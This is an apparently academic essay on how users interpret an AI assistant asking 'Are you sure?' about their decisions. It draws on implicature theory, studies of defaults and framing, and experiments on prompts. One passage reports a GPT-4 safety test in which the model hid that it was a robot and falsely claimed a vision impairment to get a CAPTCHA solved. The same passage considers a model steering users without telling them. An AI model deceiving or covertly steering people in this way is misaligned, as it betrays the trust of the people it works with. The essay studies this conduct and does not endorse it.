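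These results come from young children guessing at facts without evidence, so even a faint hint could easily sway them. Earlier studies found that four-year-olds change their answers to repeated questions more than adults do. The wording differs too. BOLD's *Children's shifting responses are more than what they seem*, a popular account by one of the researchers, describes the experimenter as asking "Are you sure?", but "Is that your final guess?" more openly invites children to change their answer.

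The prediction that a query from a harsh adult is reassuring remains untested. The researchers tried a condition in which the experimenter told children "No, that's wrong" and responded to right answers with "Are you sure?", but they dropped it because the children became uncomfortable. Older children were more likely than younger ones to switch when the adult knew the answer (36 of 56 against 26 of 56). This suggests that the inference may improve with age, though the difference was only marginally significant.

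### The same arithmetic for a decision

To apply the model to decisions, "the guess is wrong" becomes "the asker disapproves of the choice." The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that an assistant disapproves of 10% of the decisions that users announce, in the limited sense that it would advise against them if a user wanted its view. It asks "Are you sure?" after 60% of those decisions and after 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, this gives:

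| | "Are you sure?" | No question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant disapproves | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| The assistant does not disapprove | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The assistant disapproves of 60 of the 105 decisions that it asks about, so a user who knew these rates and got the question should raise the probability of disapproval from 10% to 57%. The size of this increase from 10% depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. If a system asked a tenth as often, after 6% of the decisions it disapproved of and 0.5% of the others, its question would still raise the probability to 57%. With a blanket prompt, or one that appears after one decision in twenty at random, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

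Real users don't know these rates and have to guess them from experience. A user who thinks the ratio is about 2 should only raise their estimate from 10% to 18%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If someone announces a plan that they expect half of all listeners to dislike, a ratio of 12 raises their estimate from 50% to 92%. The same question therefore implies disapproval more strongly on topics that often attract it, which fits the earlier point that implied disapproval depends on the occasion.

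The trigger rule may also respond to something other than the merits of the choice. A classifier might react to swearing or to messages sent at three in the morning, in which case its question would be evidence of how upset or tired the user seemed. If the assistant thinks tired people's decisions are no worse than anyone else's, the question isn't evidence of disapproval, but the user can't see what triggered it.

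An assistant might also ask "Are you sure?" of everyone who says they are resigning but never of people who say they are staying. It then treats leaving as the choice that needs checking. A user who learns that it asks everyone who resigns can rule out a judgment of their own plan, but not a low opinion of resigning in general. The designers may have had an innocent reason for the difference, since leaving a job is usually harder to undo than staying in one.

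### From "it disapproves" to "I am wrong"

In the sticker game, a child who realises that the adult thinks the guess is wrong has effectively learned that it is wrong, because the adult looked. A user who concludes that an assistant disapproves still needs a reason to think that it knows something relevant to their aims. It might know that the user's contract requires anyone who leaves before March to repay a bonus. Or it might simply favour steady incomes, and disapprove just as much when the user would be happier elsewhere.

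Extending the invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the user is 80% confident that resigning is right by their own standards. The assistant still disapproves of 10% of such plans overall, but it is twice as likely to disapprove of a resignation the user would regret as of one they would be glad of. It therefore disapproves of about 17% of the resignations users would regret and 8% of the others. With the same trigger rule as before, it asks "Are you sure?" after 14.2% of the first group and 9.6% of the second. The question is about 1.5 times as likely after a resignation the user would regret, so hearing it should lower the user's confidence from 80% to 73%.

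If the assistant's disapproval has nothing to do with the user's aims, the user's confidence should stay at 80%, even though the user is right to think the assistant probably disapproves. In the flight example, the traveller's confidence fell to 47% because the asker had seen the answer.

### Silence as approval

When a system asks selectively, users can also learn something when it doesn't ask. In the invented example, the assistant says nothing after 895 decisions and disapproves of 40 of them, so silence lowers the probability of disapproval from 10% to about 4.5%. The question shifts the probability much more, because far fewer users get it and the average over all 1,000 users has to remain 10%.

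Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, measured something similar with news headlines. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began to label some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers." The researchers showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw the label on six of the twelve false headlines. The label lowered the average accuracy score of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187 out of 1. But participants who saw labels also rated the unlabelled false headlines slightly higher, at 0.229 against 0.220 in the group that saw no labels. Of the participants asked about the unlabelled headlines, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

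The effect was small, about a third as large as that of the warnings themselves, perhaps because the label was easy to miss. In a second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Some participants saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. They would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% among people who saw no stamps. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because participants could now tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

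If an assistant sometimes asks "Are you sure?", people might similarly take its silence to mean that it has no objection to a plan, even when it has never assessed the plan. The effect is probably weaker than with headlines, because many users will never have seen the question and may not know that the assistant could have asked it. Pennycook and colleagues showed participants stamped and unstamped stories in the same session, and in the second study they explained the stamps beforehand.

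### Information leakage

A doctor can say that 85% of patients survive a treatment or that 15% die. These two frames are logically equivalent, because each is true exactly when the other is. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that responding to them differently is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker picked. Otherwise, the choice of frame leaks information. For example, a patient who hears the death rate might infer that the doctor is worried about the treatment.

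McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, went further and argued that ignoring a frame can be irrational when it reveals something relevant. A framing effect may thus come partly from what people infer about the speaker. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of minced beef, where "25% fat" may suggest to shoppers that beef usually has less. The shopper from the first section who avoids yoghurt labelled "10% fat" may be reasoning in the same way. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" likewise leaves the options unchanged, but the user knows it could have just drafted the letter.

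If people respond to frames because of what the speaker's choice reveals, they should respond less when the speaker had no choice. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were competing and the listener had reason to distrust hints. When the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame, it shrank only in some of the experiments. An assistant that asks everyone "Are you sure?" resembles a speaker with no freedom. This suggests that some users who know it asks everyone will still react as if it had singled them out, even though the question gives them no information about their choice.

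### Defaults as recommendations

The best evidence that people draw such conclusions about whoever arranges a choice comes from defaults, the options that apply to people who do nothing. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who were willing to be organ donors, and thought others ought to be, were more likely to make donation the default when they played policymaker. Participants who were told only which default a policymaker had chosen inferred that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to think people ought to donate.

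*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, reproduced three of the four studies. It added a condition in which policymakers set no default, and participants still drew conclusions about what the policymakers wanted. They also saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. Similarly, an assistant's silence can lead users to assume that it approves.

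These guesses are often accurate. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2021), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, asked 146 students to imagine arranging lunch with a friend and told each which of two restaurants they preferred. The students chose between two text messages, each proposing one restaurant and offering to switch to the other, and 87.7% proposed the restaurant they had been told they preferred. People did worse on more complicated tasks. In one of these, repeated from an earlier study, only 38.6% chose the default that served their goal. In a simpler version, 61.5% did.

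McKenzie, Leong and Sher also describe an experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which people set defaults for a partner over repeated rounds. Those setting the defaults chose the helpful one 98% of the time when both players' interests matched, but only 56% of the time when they conflicted. Listeners therefore have good reason to take hints from people who share their aims and to be wary of hints from others.

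*Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017), a review of how people respond to the way officials and companies arrange choices, gives examples from outside the laboratory. In one field study, about a third of the employees who kept their employer's default retirement plan said they thought it was the recommended one. In studies of charitable giving, a low reference amount lowered donations more when the researchers presented it as a suggestion than when they said they had picked it at random. People can't infer anyone's opinion from a random amount, just as they can't from a random or blanket prompt.

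Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi invited employees to commit to saving more out of future pay rises, but only after the employees had turned down a plan that would start immediately. This increased both the number of employees who saved and the amount they saved. When John Beshears and colleagues instead offered employees the options of saving now and saving later together, total contributions fell. In their review, Krijnen and colleagues explain that an employer who offers "later" from the start seems not to think that saving is urgent, and a follow-up laboratory experiment by Beshears's team supported this explanation. An assistant could send a similar signal by offering to draft a resignation letter next week when the user has asked for it today.

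People who distrust whoever set up the choice may do the opposite of what they think that person wants. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill that would make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. The following month, registrations of refusal rose to roughly 40 times their usual level, and some existing donors withdrew their consent. A user who suspects that an assistant's maker wants people to be cautious might similarly become more determined to resign after being asked "Are you sure?"

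A selective prompt might also suggest something about the user as a person. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) ran four studies and found that an advertisement chosen for someone because of their online behaviour can act as a label for that person. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), people felt more environmentally conscious after seeing a targeted advertisement for a "green" product, but only if they knew that their browsing history had prompted it. The effect therefore depended on what they believed had triggered the advertisement. Someone who gets "Are you sure?" might similarly start to think of themselves as impulsive. The support for that guess is weak, because other researchers do not seem to have repeated this single set of studies, and being a buyer of green products is a more flattering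 label than being impulsive.

People can also draw these conclusions without acting on them. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate a well-known default effect on consent to receive health information, but did not find it there or in a version about organ donation. They did find that positive wording raised consent.

In earlier hypothetical surveys, 42% of people said they would donate their organs if they had to tick a box to opt in, against 79% if they had to answer yes or no. One proposed explanation was that people take an opt-in box to mean that officials recommend not donating. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) tested both forms of the question on real decisions by letting 1,043 Massachusetts residents change their actual status in the state donor registry. The form of the question made no significant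 difference, and registration records from states that had changed their forms showed no overall difference either.

Many more people changed their choice after being asked to reconsider, nearly all by registering. Of the participants who weren't registered, 27.1% signed up, while fewer than 1% of registered donors withdrew. Kessler and Roth asked everyone, so nobody could take the question as a judgment of their own earlier choice. Some of those who signed up may have intended to for years.

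## Whether an AI can mean disapproval, and whether users hear it

The calculations in the last section treat "Are you sure?" as evidence, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles, so they work even if nobody is telling the user anything. If a classifier triggers the question whenever a plan resembles ones its designers thought unwise, a user can conclude that the designers would probably dislike the plan, even if none of them meant to say so. Letting someone find out that you disapprove is different from telling them, and Grice's theory of meaning is largely about that difference.

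On Grice's account, a speaker means something by intending the listener to believe it and to recognise that intention. Saul (2002), in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, gives a version with a third condition, that the speaker isn't trying to deceive the listener about either intention. Suppose a woman tells her father that she is resigning, and he asks "Are you sure?" slowly, with raised eyebrows. He wants her to know that he thinks resigning is a mistake, and to see that he wants this, so he has meant it. If he had instead been trying to sound supportive and his voice gave him away, she would learn the same thing, but he wouldn't have meant it.

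A machine can certainly give away information, but it is less clear that the machine, or someone behind it, can mean disapproval. Whether users hear disapproval is a separate question that needs experiments to settle.

### Intending, inferring and making available

In one of Saul's examples, she writes a letter of reference for Fred, a bad philosopher and a petty thief, that mentions only his typing. She expects philosophers to read it and infer that she thinks little of him. But Fred is applying for a job as a typist, so his prospective employers take it as a good reference. Saul calls what she tried and failed to suggest an utterer-implicature. In another example, she praises only the typing of Felix, an excellent philosopher, because she wrongly believes that he wants a typing job. A philosophy department gets the letter and concludes that she thinks little of him. This is an audience-implicature,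 something the readers took her to be suggesting although she had no idea that they would.

Conversational implicature in Grice's own sense is neither of these, because it isn't wholly under the control of the speaker or the listener. Grice set three conditions for it:

1. The listener presumes that the speaker is cooperating.
2. The listener has to suppose that the speaker thinks the implied thing, or the remark would not fit that presumption.
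3. The speaker thinks that the listener can work this out.

Saul argues that a speaker who meets these conditions has made the suggestion available, whether or not anybody notices it. She imagines a letter that lists Wesley's strengths in philosophy as punctuality, a taste for attractive fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. If a hurried committee takes in only the "encyclopaedic knowledge", hires him and complains, Saul can answer that it should have noticed what the letter suggested.

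The three conditions don't obviously require the speaker to intend the suggestion. Saul describes a long, detailed and entirely neutral letter for Roland, another weak philosopher. The writer knows that a careful reader would see what the lack of praise means, but hopes the committee will be too impressed by the detail to think about it. Saul leaves open whether this is an implicature that nobody meant. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, holds that what a listener infers without the speaker intending it should not count as an implicature.

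The second condition is the harder one for "Are you sure?" to meet. The user doesn't have to suppose that the assistant disapproves, because the assistant might just as well suspect that the user is wavering or has missed something. So a user who hears disapproval in a first "Are you sure?" has often drawn an audience-implicature, while the assistant has more plausibly made available only an unspecified doubt. But if the user has explained that they have thought about their decision for a year and signed a new contract, and the assistant asks again, disapproval is one of the few explanations left.

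### The model as speaker

To mean disapproval, the model itself would need something like an intention about what the user believes. Recent philosophers have mostly discussed whether chatbots can assert things, but the same problem applies to "Are you sure?" because the question implies a claim.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the main objections to the idea that chatbots can assert things. A speaker who asserts something should understand the words, and a system trained only on text may not. The speaker should also be able to form beliefs and intentions. Ants that happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would not be asserting anything. On Grice's account, the speaker must also be able to think about other minds, because the speaker's intention concerns what someone else will believe and recognise.

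Another objection is that a speaker must be answerable to the rules of assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if the people it deals with can sanction it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training can make it respond to their ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests to damage. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints.

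In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in arguing that language models learn only correlations and so cannot understand causes. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher when worshippers there had prayed for rain within the past month, probably because droughts made people pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation alone can't show whether praying brings rain. According to a leading theory in psychology, people understand beliefs and desires through what causes them and what they cause. If so, a model with no grasp of causes would have no concept of a belief and could not intend to change one.

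The argument's weakest premise seems to be the one about causes. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers disagree with Pearl. He also acknowledges that language models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, though he attributes this to a different mechanism from the human one. The text that models learn from also contains many statements about what causes what. And companies now train assistants partly on the results of the assistants' own actions, which is closer to experimenting than to studying records.

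Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, raise a doubt that applies more directly to "Are you sure?" Developers train chatbots against a reward model, which predicts which replies people would rate highly. It scores text, and nothing guarantees that it rewards getting a particular idea across. A chatbot might, for instance, have learned to begin with "Yes" whichever answer it then gives. Similarly, if raters liked replies that ended with a caring question, a model might ask "Are you sure?" for that reason, largely regardless of the user's plan.

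Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning. They imagine a doctor who texts a nurse a message meant for the doctor's own child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse carries out a test at four, it would be bizarre to say that the message meant nothing, though the doctor didn't intend to instruct the nurse. By the same reasoning, "Are you sure?" on a screen is a real question about certainty, whatever produced it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees, partly because specific intentions are often needed to settle what ambiguous words refer to. But even if the question has its literal meaning, it doesn't follow that it implies disapproval. The disapproval isn't in the words, so it has to come from what some speaker thinks.

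There is a serious case on the other side. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots are useful because they are informative often enough, and that informing people is arguably part of their function. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. They defend what they say, give reasons for it and take it back when it proves wrong, much as people do after asserting something. If a user responds with "Why do you ask?", a chat model, unlike a pop-up, can reply that leaving a job before March means repaying a bonus, and drop the point when the user says that the new employer will cover it.

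*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds something analogous to communicative intentions in a safety test of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, and it then told the worker it had a vision impairment. A model could likewise write in its reasoning that a user is acting in anger and that a question might make them reconsider, and then ask "Are you sure?" Whether it meant disapproval would still depend on whether it wanted the user to recognise this reasoning. If it hoped the user would reconsider without noticing why, it would be steering the user without telling them anything.

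Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in attributing meaning to AI. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they accept that a theory of speech can ignore calculators, but argue that advanced AI systems behave in complicated ways that a description of their circuits doesn't explain and an account of what they mean might. They admit that this is not proof. Cappelen and Dever call for a less human-centred theory of assertion but don't supply one, so Williams and Bayne doubt that their approach will work. They prefer a middle category, proto-assertion, modelled on how children gradually come to make assertions. On that view, a chat model's "Are you sure?" might be a borderline case of implying something.

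Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models aren't cooperative partners in conversation, because cooperative speakers respect their listeners, we owe respect to anyone who respects us, and we owe none to language models. But Grice's first condition requires only that the listener presume cooperation, and someone who asks an assistant for help with a letter normally does. If the sceptics are right, the model instead fails the third condition, because a model that thinks nothing about its listener cannot think that the listener will work something out. Users would then be left with audience-implicatures, unless somebody other than the model is the speaker.

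### The developer and the business

People can speak through other people and through objects. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, which Williams and Bayne discuss, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour, and the request she makes is his. Stone and Stojnić accept that a bank's form letters and the automatic signs at a railway station similarly get their meaning from the people who designed them. The designers don't need to meet the readers, just as whoever puts up a "Jesus loves you" billboard doesn't need to meet the motorists who pass it.

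How far a confirmation question can express disapproval depends on how much of it someone decided in advance. Suppose an employer's website asks "Are you sure you want to resign?" whenever anyone clicks "Resign." A designer chose the words and the moment, so the designer could mean something by the question. But since everyone who clicks sees it, it could convey at most a low opinion of resigning in general.

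When a classifier triggers the question, as with Tinder's prompt about possibly offensive messages, a person still writes the words but software picks who sees them. Tinder's team can mean that messages of this sort deserve a second thought, but nobody on the team has read the user's message or formed a view of it. When the classifier mistakes a private joke for an insult, the user gets a question meant for someone else, like the nurse who got the text meant for the doctor's child.

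When a chat model asks the question unprompted, nobody has chosen the words or the moment. Stone and Stojnić write that engineers design chatbots, but "they do not transparently design the form and content of chatbot output." Williams and Bayne raise a similar problem for the idea that chatbots speak for somebody. The girl buying flour obviously speaks for her father, but in a typical chatbot conversation it isn't obvious whom the chatbot would be speaking for. Löhr also rejects the idea in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that users can't make sense of these conversations without treating the chatbot itself as the one making commitments.

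| | Who chose the words | What decides when it appears | Who could mean disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pop-up | A designer | A rule the designer wrote | The designer, about that kind of action |
| Classifier-triggered prompt | A designer | Software that a team trained or tuned | The team, about a category of messages |
| A chat model's own question | The model | Tendencies from training, plus any instructions | Possibly nobody |

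The instructions in the last row add a third possible author, the business that deploys the model. Businesses usually give a chat model written instructions that the customer doesn't see. A phone company might tell its assistant to ask customers whether they are sure before cancelling a contract. The model may word the question differently each time, but the company wants it asked because it wants to keep the customer. This is much like the father and the flour, except that the customer can't tell whether the question comes from the company's instructions or the model's default behavior.

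A developer can also become the source of a suggestion by learning that users hear it. Suppose nobody at a company expected "Are you sure?" to sound disapproving, but user tests show that many people hear it that way. If the company leaves the question unchanged, it knows what users will infer, and it resembles the writer of Roland's letter, who would prefer that readers missed the point but knows that they could get it. The company is then much closer to making the disapproval available than it was before the tests, even if it still doesn't want to convey it. A later section discusses what the company owes users in that case.

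Users also disagree about who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral chatbot reply and one that steered the user. Participants blamed the company and its developers, the model, or the user, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. They easily noticed steering that broke strong norms, such as a chatbot posing as an authority, but often saw politeness and flattery as normal chatbot behaviour. A bland "Are you sure?" might well seem normal too. With 34 participants, the study is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

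### Do people react to a machine as they would to a person?

Users could hear disapproval even if no one meant it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, which they summed up as "computers are social actors." In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People rated the computer more favorably when it asked for the rating itself than when they answered the same questions on paper or on a different computer, as if it had a stake in the answer. Someone who responds this way might also hear an opinion in "Are you sure?" that they wouldn't hear in the same words on a form.

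The finding may not have lasted. Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people no longer responded socially to a desktop computer. She suggested that the effect may hold only while a technology is new. Her result makes the old politeness studies weak evidence about users today, but it doesn't show that people treat chatbots as mere tools, because a chat model is much more like a conversation partner than any 1990s desktop.

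Other research suggests that people feel less judged by machines than by humans. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk about their lives with an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked when technology did it without human involvement, because they worried less about negative judgment.

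A user can feel unjudged as a person and still think the assistant has a low opinion of the plan, so these results need not conflict with those of Nass and his colleagues. Someone might happily tell a chatbot about a humiliating row with their boss and also take its "Are you sure?" as a sign that resigning is unwise. The animated interviewer also never challenged a decision. People may feel comfortable talking to a machine partly because they believe it forms no opinions, and an assistant that asks whether they are sure could weaken that belief.

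Some evidence also suggests that users don't read much into when an AI chooses to speak. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each judge 18 responses from a system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Participants rated the answers of the systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of the system that always answered, even though being selective might have made a system's remaining answers seem more trustworthy. In the fact-checking experiments in the last section, by contrast, people did treat the absence of a warning as a small sign of truth. This may be because a warning label shows that somebody checks stories, while a refusal might only make the system seem incapable. "Are you sure?" is probably closer to the label, since it singles out something the user said, but nobody has shown this.

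*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) also studied what questions imply, though with people as the imagined speakers. A language model placed each of 300 everyday questions in several contexts, and people chose what the speaker was most likely implying. "Have you done your homework?" could be a scolding when a father asks a daughter who is playing a computer game, or could imply "I doubt you've finished your homework" when someone asks a tutee who has just called to cancel a session. On 400 of the harder cases, people agreed with the consensus reading about 88% of the time, and the best of twelve language models did so about 67% of the time. The models often picked harsher readings. When an older sibling asked a struggling younger one, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people heard an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model may therefore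 be a poor guide to how its own questions sound.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, ran three experiments on how well models understand what people imply, rather than the reverse, and found that people preferred replies from models instructed to look for implied meaning. They also cite work by Nishihata and colleagues in which people judged indirect cues differently depending on whether an agent appeared to be autonomous or a tool, which is a reason to expect an assistant that acts on its own to seem more opinionated than a dialog box. But no published experiment appears to have tested what people think an AI implies when it asks them "Are you sure?" about a personal decision. The claim that users hear disapproval therefore rests on how people understand each other and on studies of machines doing other things.

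### Questions that signal attention

In the closest recent experiment on an assistant's questions, people welcomed them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it. The other half got an answer straight away. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and kept them to about the same length. Each person saw one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the lock had to be in place within a week.

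| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

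All of these differences were statistically significant. The questions changed how finished the task felt, but they don't seem to have changed people's general opinion of the assistant, since ratings of trust in it did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers whose mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, but only 43% of those whose mistake was elsewhere. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%).

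Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have answered a question may feel that they and the assistant have settled the matter. Or they may relax because the reply visibly follows their preference, since the answers were better tailored in the group that was asked questions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the assistant always used what people told it. Participants also knew that their decisions were imaginary.

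An assistant's question can therefore convey attention rather than doubt, and this probably depends largely on how the assistant uses the answer. "Would you rather install it yourself?" has two acceptable answers, and both improve the help. "Are you sure you want to resign?" comes after the user has chosen, and a "yes" doesn't help the assistant, so the user looks for another reason for the question. If the answer does change the help, for example because the assistant drafts a firmer letter for someone who is certain, the question may come across more like those about the lock.

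The experiment also points to a less obvious way the question could mislead, by implying approval rather than disapproval. A user who answers "yes" and then gets a well-written letter may feel that the assistant has checked the plan and found nothing wrong, when it has only taken their word for it.

### What the assistant could know

The preschoolers in the last section switched cups more often when the adult knew where the sticker was. Similarly, how much an "Are you sure?" should trouble a user depends on what they think the assistant knows. Most people would assume a chatbot knows more than they do about notice periods or tax. They have much less reason to think it knows whether they would miss their colleagues, or how hard another year of dreading Mondays would be for them.

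In *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (2022), Longoni and Cian found that people preferred an AI's recommendation when they cared about how well a product worked, and a human's when they cared about how much they would enjoy it. Choosing a job involves both, so an assistant's doubt about a job's pension should count for more with users than its doubt about whether they will be happy there.

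An invented example shows how much this should weaken the inference. Suppose a user who would regret one choice in five is 80% confident in a choice when an assistant asks "Are you sure?" Suppose also that an assistant that understood the user's aims would ask this after 40% of the choices the user would later regret and 10% of the others, which is 16% of all choices. An assistant that knew nothing about those aims would ask just as often overall, but after 16% of each kind of choice.

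| How likely the user thinks it is that the assistant understands their aims | Confidence after the question |
|---|---|
| Certain | 50% |
| 25% | about 73% |
| 10% | about 77% |
| Certain that it doesn't | 80% |

Being asked "Are you sure?" would lower a user's confidence in their choice from 80% to 50% if they were certain the assistant understood what they want, but it should hardly change their confidence if they think the chance of that is only one in ten. If the doubt could be about a fact, it still makes sense to ask the assistant what it has in mind. An answer such as "Your contract has a repayment clause" is worth checking, while "Many people regret leaving without savings" has little bearing on a user who has savings.

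The user may also have good reason to give the assistant's "Are you sure?" some of the weight of a friend's. Someone who has complained to it about their job every evening for six months has told it things their friends may not know, and an assistant with access to their e-mail and calendar could notice that they threaten to resign after every quarterly review. But the participants who answered two questions about a smart lock also felt better understood, and they went on to accept more wrong answers. Feeling understood by an assistant is poor evidence that it understands you, so a user may give too much weight to the doubt they hear in its question.

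## How the question can change a choice

Suppose five people tell an assistant they are resigning, it asks each of them "Are you sure?", and all five stay in their jobs. The first thinks the assistant may have noticed something in her contract. The second doesn't want it to think he is reckless. The third takes the question as a request to reconsider and complies. The fourth, while working out what to answer, remembers that her visa depends on this employer. The fifth closes the window, intending to return to the resignation letter later, and never does.

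A log of the conversations would show five reversals, but a different mechanism led to each one: information, approval-seeking, demand, attention or effort. Each mechanism leads to different expectations about who changes their choice, in which direction and for how long.

| Route | Who is likeliest to change | Direction | How long it lasts | Does it need implied disapproval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
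| Information | People who think the assistant knows more than they do | Toward what it seems to favour | Until they check and find nothing | No, a doubt about the facts is enough |
| Approval-seeking | People who care what the assistant thinks of them | Toward what it seems to favour | Until it can no longer see what they do | Yes |
| Demand | Attentive, obliging people who guess what the question is for | Toward the guessed purpose, though a few do the opposite | Perhaps only as long as the conversation | No, a guess that it wants a rethink is enough |
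| Attention | People who decided quickly or forgot something | Either way | As long as the remembered reason holds | No |
| Effort | People who didn't much mind either way | Toward doing nothing | Until something reminds them | No |

### Information and approval

In the information route, which the earlier calculations described, the question changes a choice because it is evidence that the asker knows something. That evidence should matter less to people who have done their own thinking. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI suggestion. When the suggestion openly disagreed with them, they switched 42.9% of the time, but a switch was 18% less likely for each doubling of the time they had spent on the first choice. The attention route would lead to much the same result, though, because people who have thought for longer have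 probably forgotten less.

An assistant's track record should matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, when participants got feedback, an assistant with a helpful record persuaded them more than one with an unhelpful record. On the last question, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and participants agreed with it 29% of the time. People who change their minds because they think an assistant knows something can end up worse off. "Are you sure?" also gives them less to check than an argument does.

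A user may change a choice to avoid looking rash to the assistant, even if they believe it knows nothing useful. This is approval-seeking, the only one of the five routes that requires implied disapproval, or at least the fear of it. It should be weaker with a machine than with a parent, since the people who thought a computer was interviewing them worried less about the impression they made. It should also disappear when the assistant can't see what the user does, and the user can still send the letter then.

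Demand is similar, but the user is trying to do what the question seems to call for, regardless of what the assistant thinks of them. People do this with forms when they change an answer because a box turned red. The two motives are hard to tell apart by observing the user. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants tended to confirm a study's hypothesis, but how far they did so depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or experimenter. By analogy, a user who likes an assistant may be more likely to go along with it.

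### Attention, effort and the cautious option

The clearest evidence for the attention route comes from *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026), in which 109 people played Connect Four against a computer and submitted their moves through a cryptocurrency wallet. In some games the moves went through automatically. In others the wallet asked players to confirm every move, good or bad, so they had no reason to think that anyone disapproved. Even so, 35 of them cancelled a total of 66 moves and picked a different column. A program that scored moves from 0 to 1 rated the replacement higher in 30 cases, the same in 21 and lower in 15, and the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.737.

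Effort can't explain those changes, because a player who cancelled had to choose and confirm again. Some of the cancelled moves may have been misclicks, though resignations hardly ever are. The 39 players in the study's second, better balanced round won 21.2% of their games with the box and 9.5% without it. Even so, players in both rounds found the version with the box more frustrating and thought they played better without it.

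Asking people about something they might do also influences whether they later do it, as *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* describes. Researchers have proposed many explanations, and most don't require the asker to have an opinion.

The effort of replying should matter little if the user only has to type "yes." It matters more if the assistant withholds the requested letter until the user replies, because some people will leave without answering. They should mostly be the people who cared least about the letter, and the wording of the question should make no difference to them. Some may write the letter themselves, so a company that counted abandoned conversations as changed minds would overstate the question's effect.

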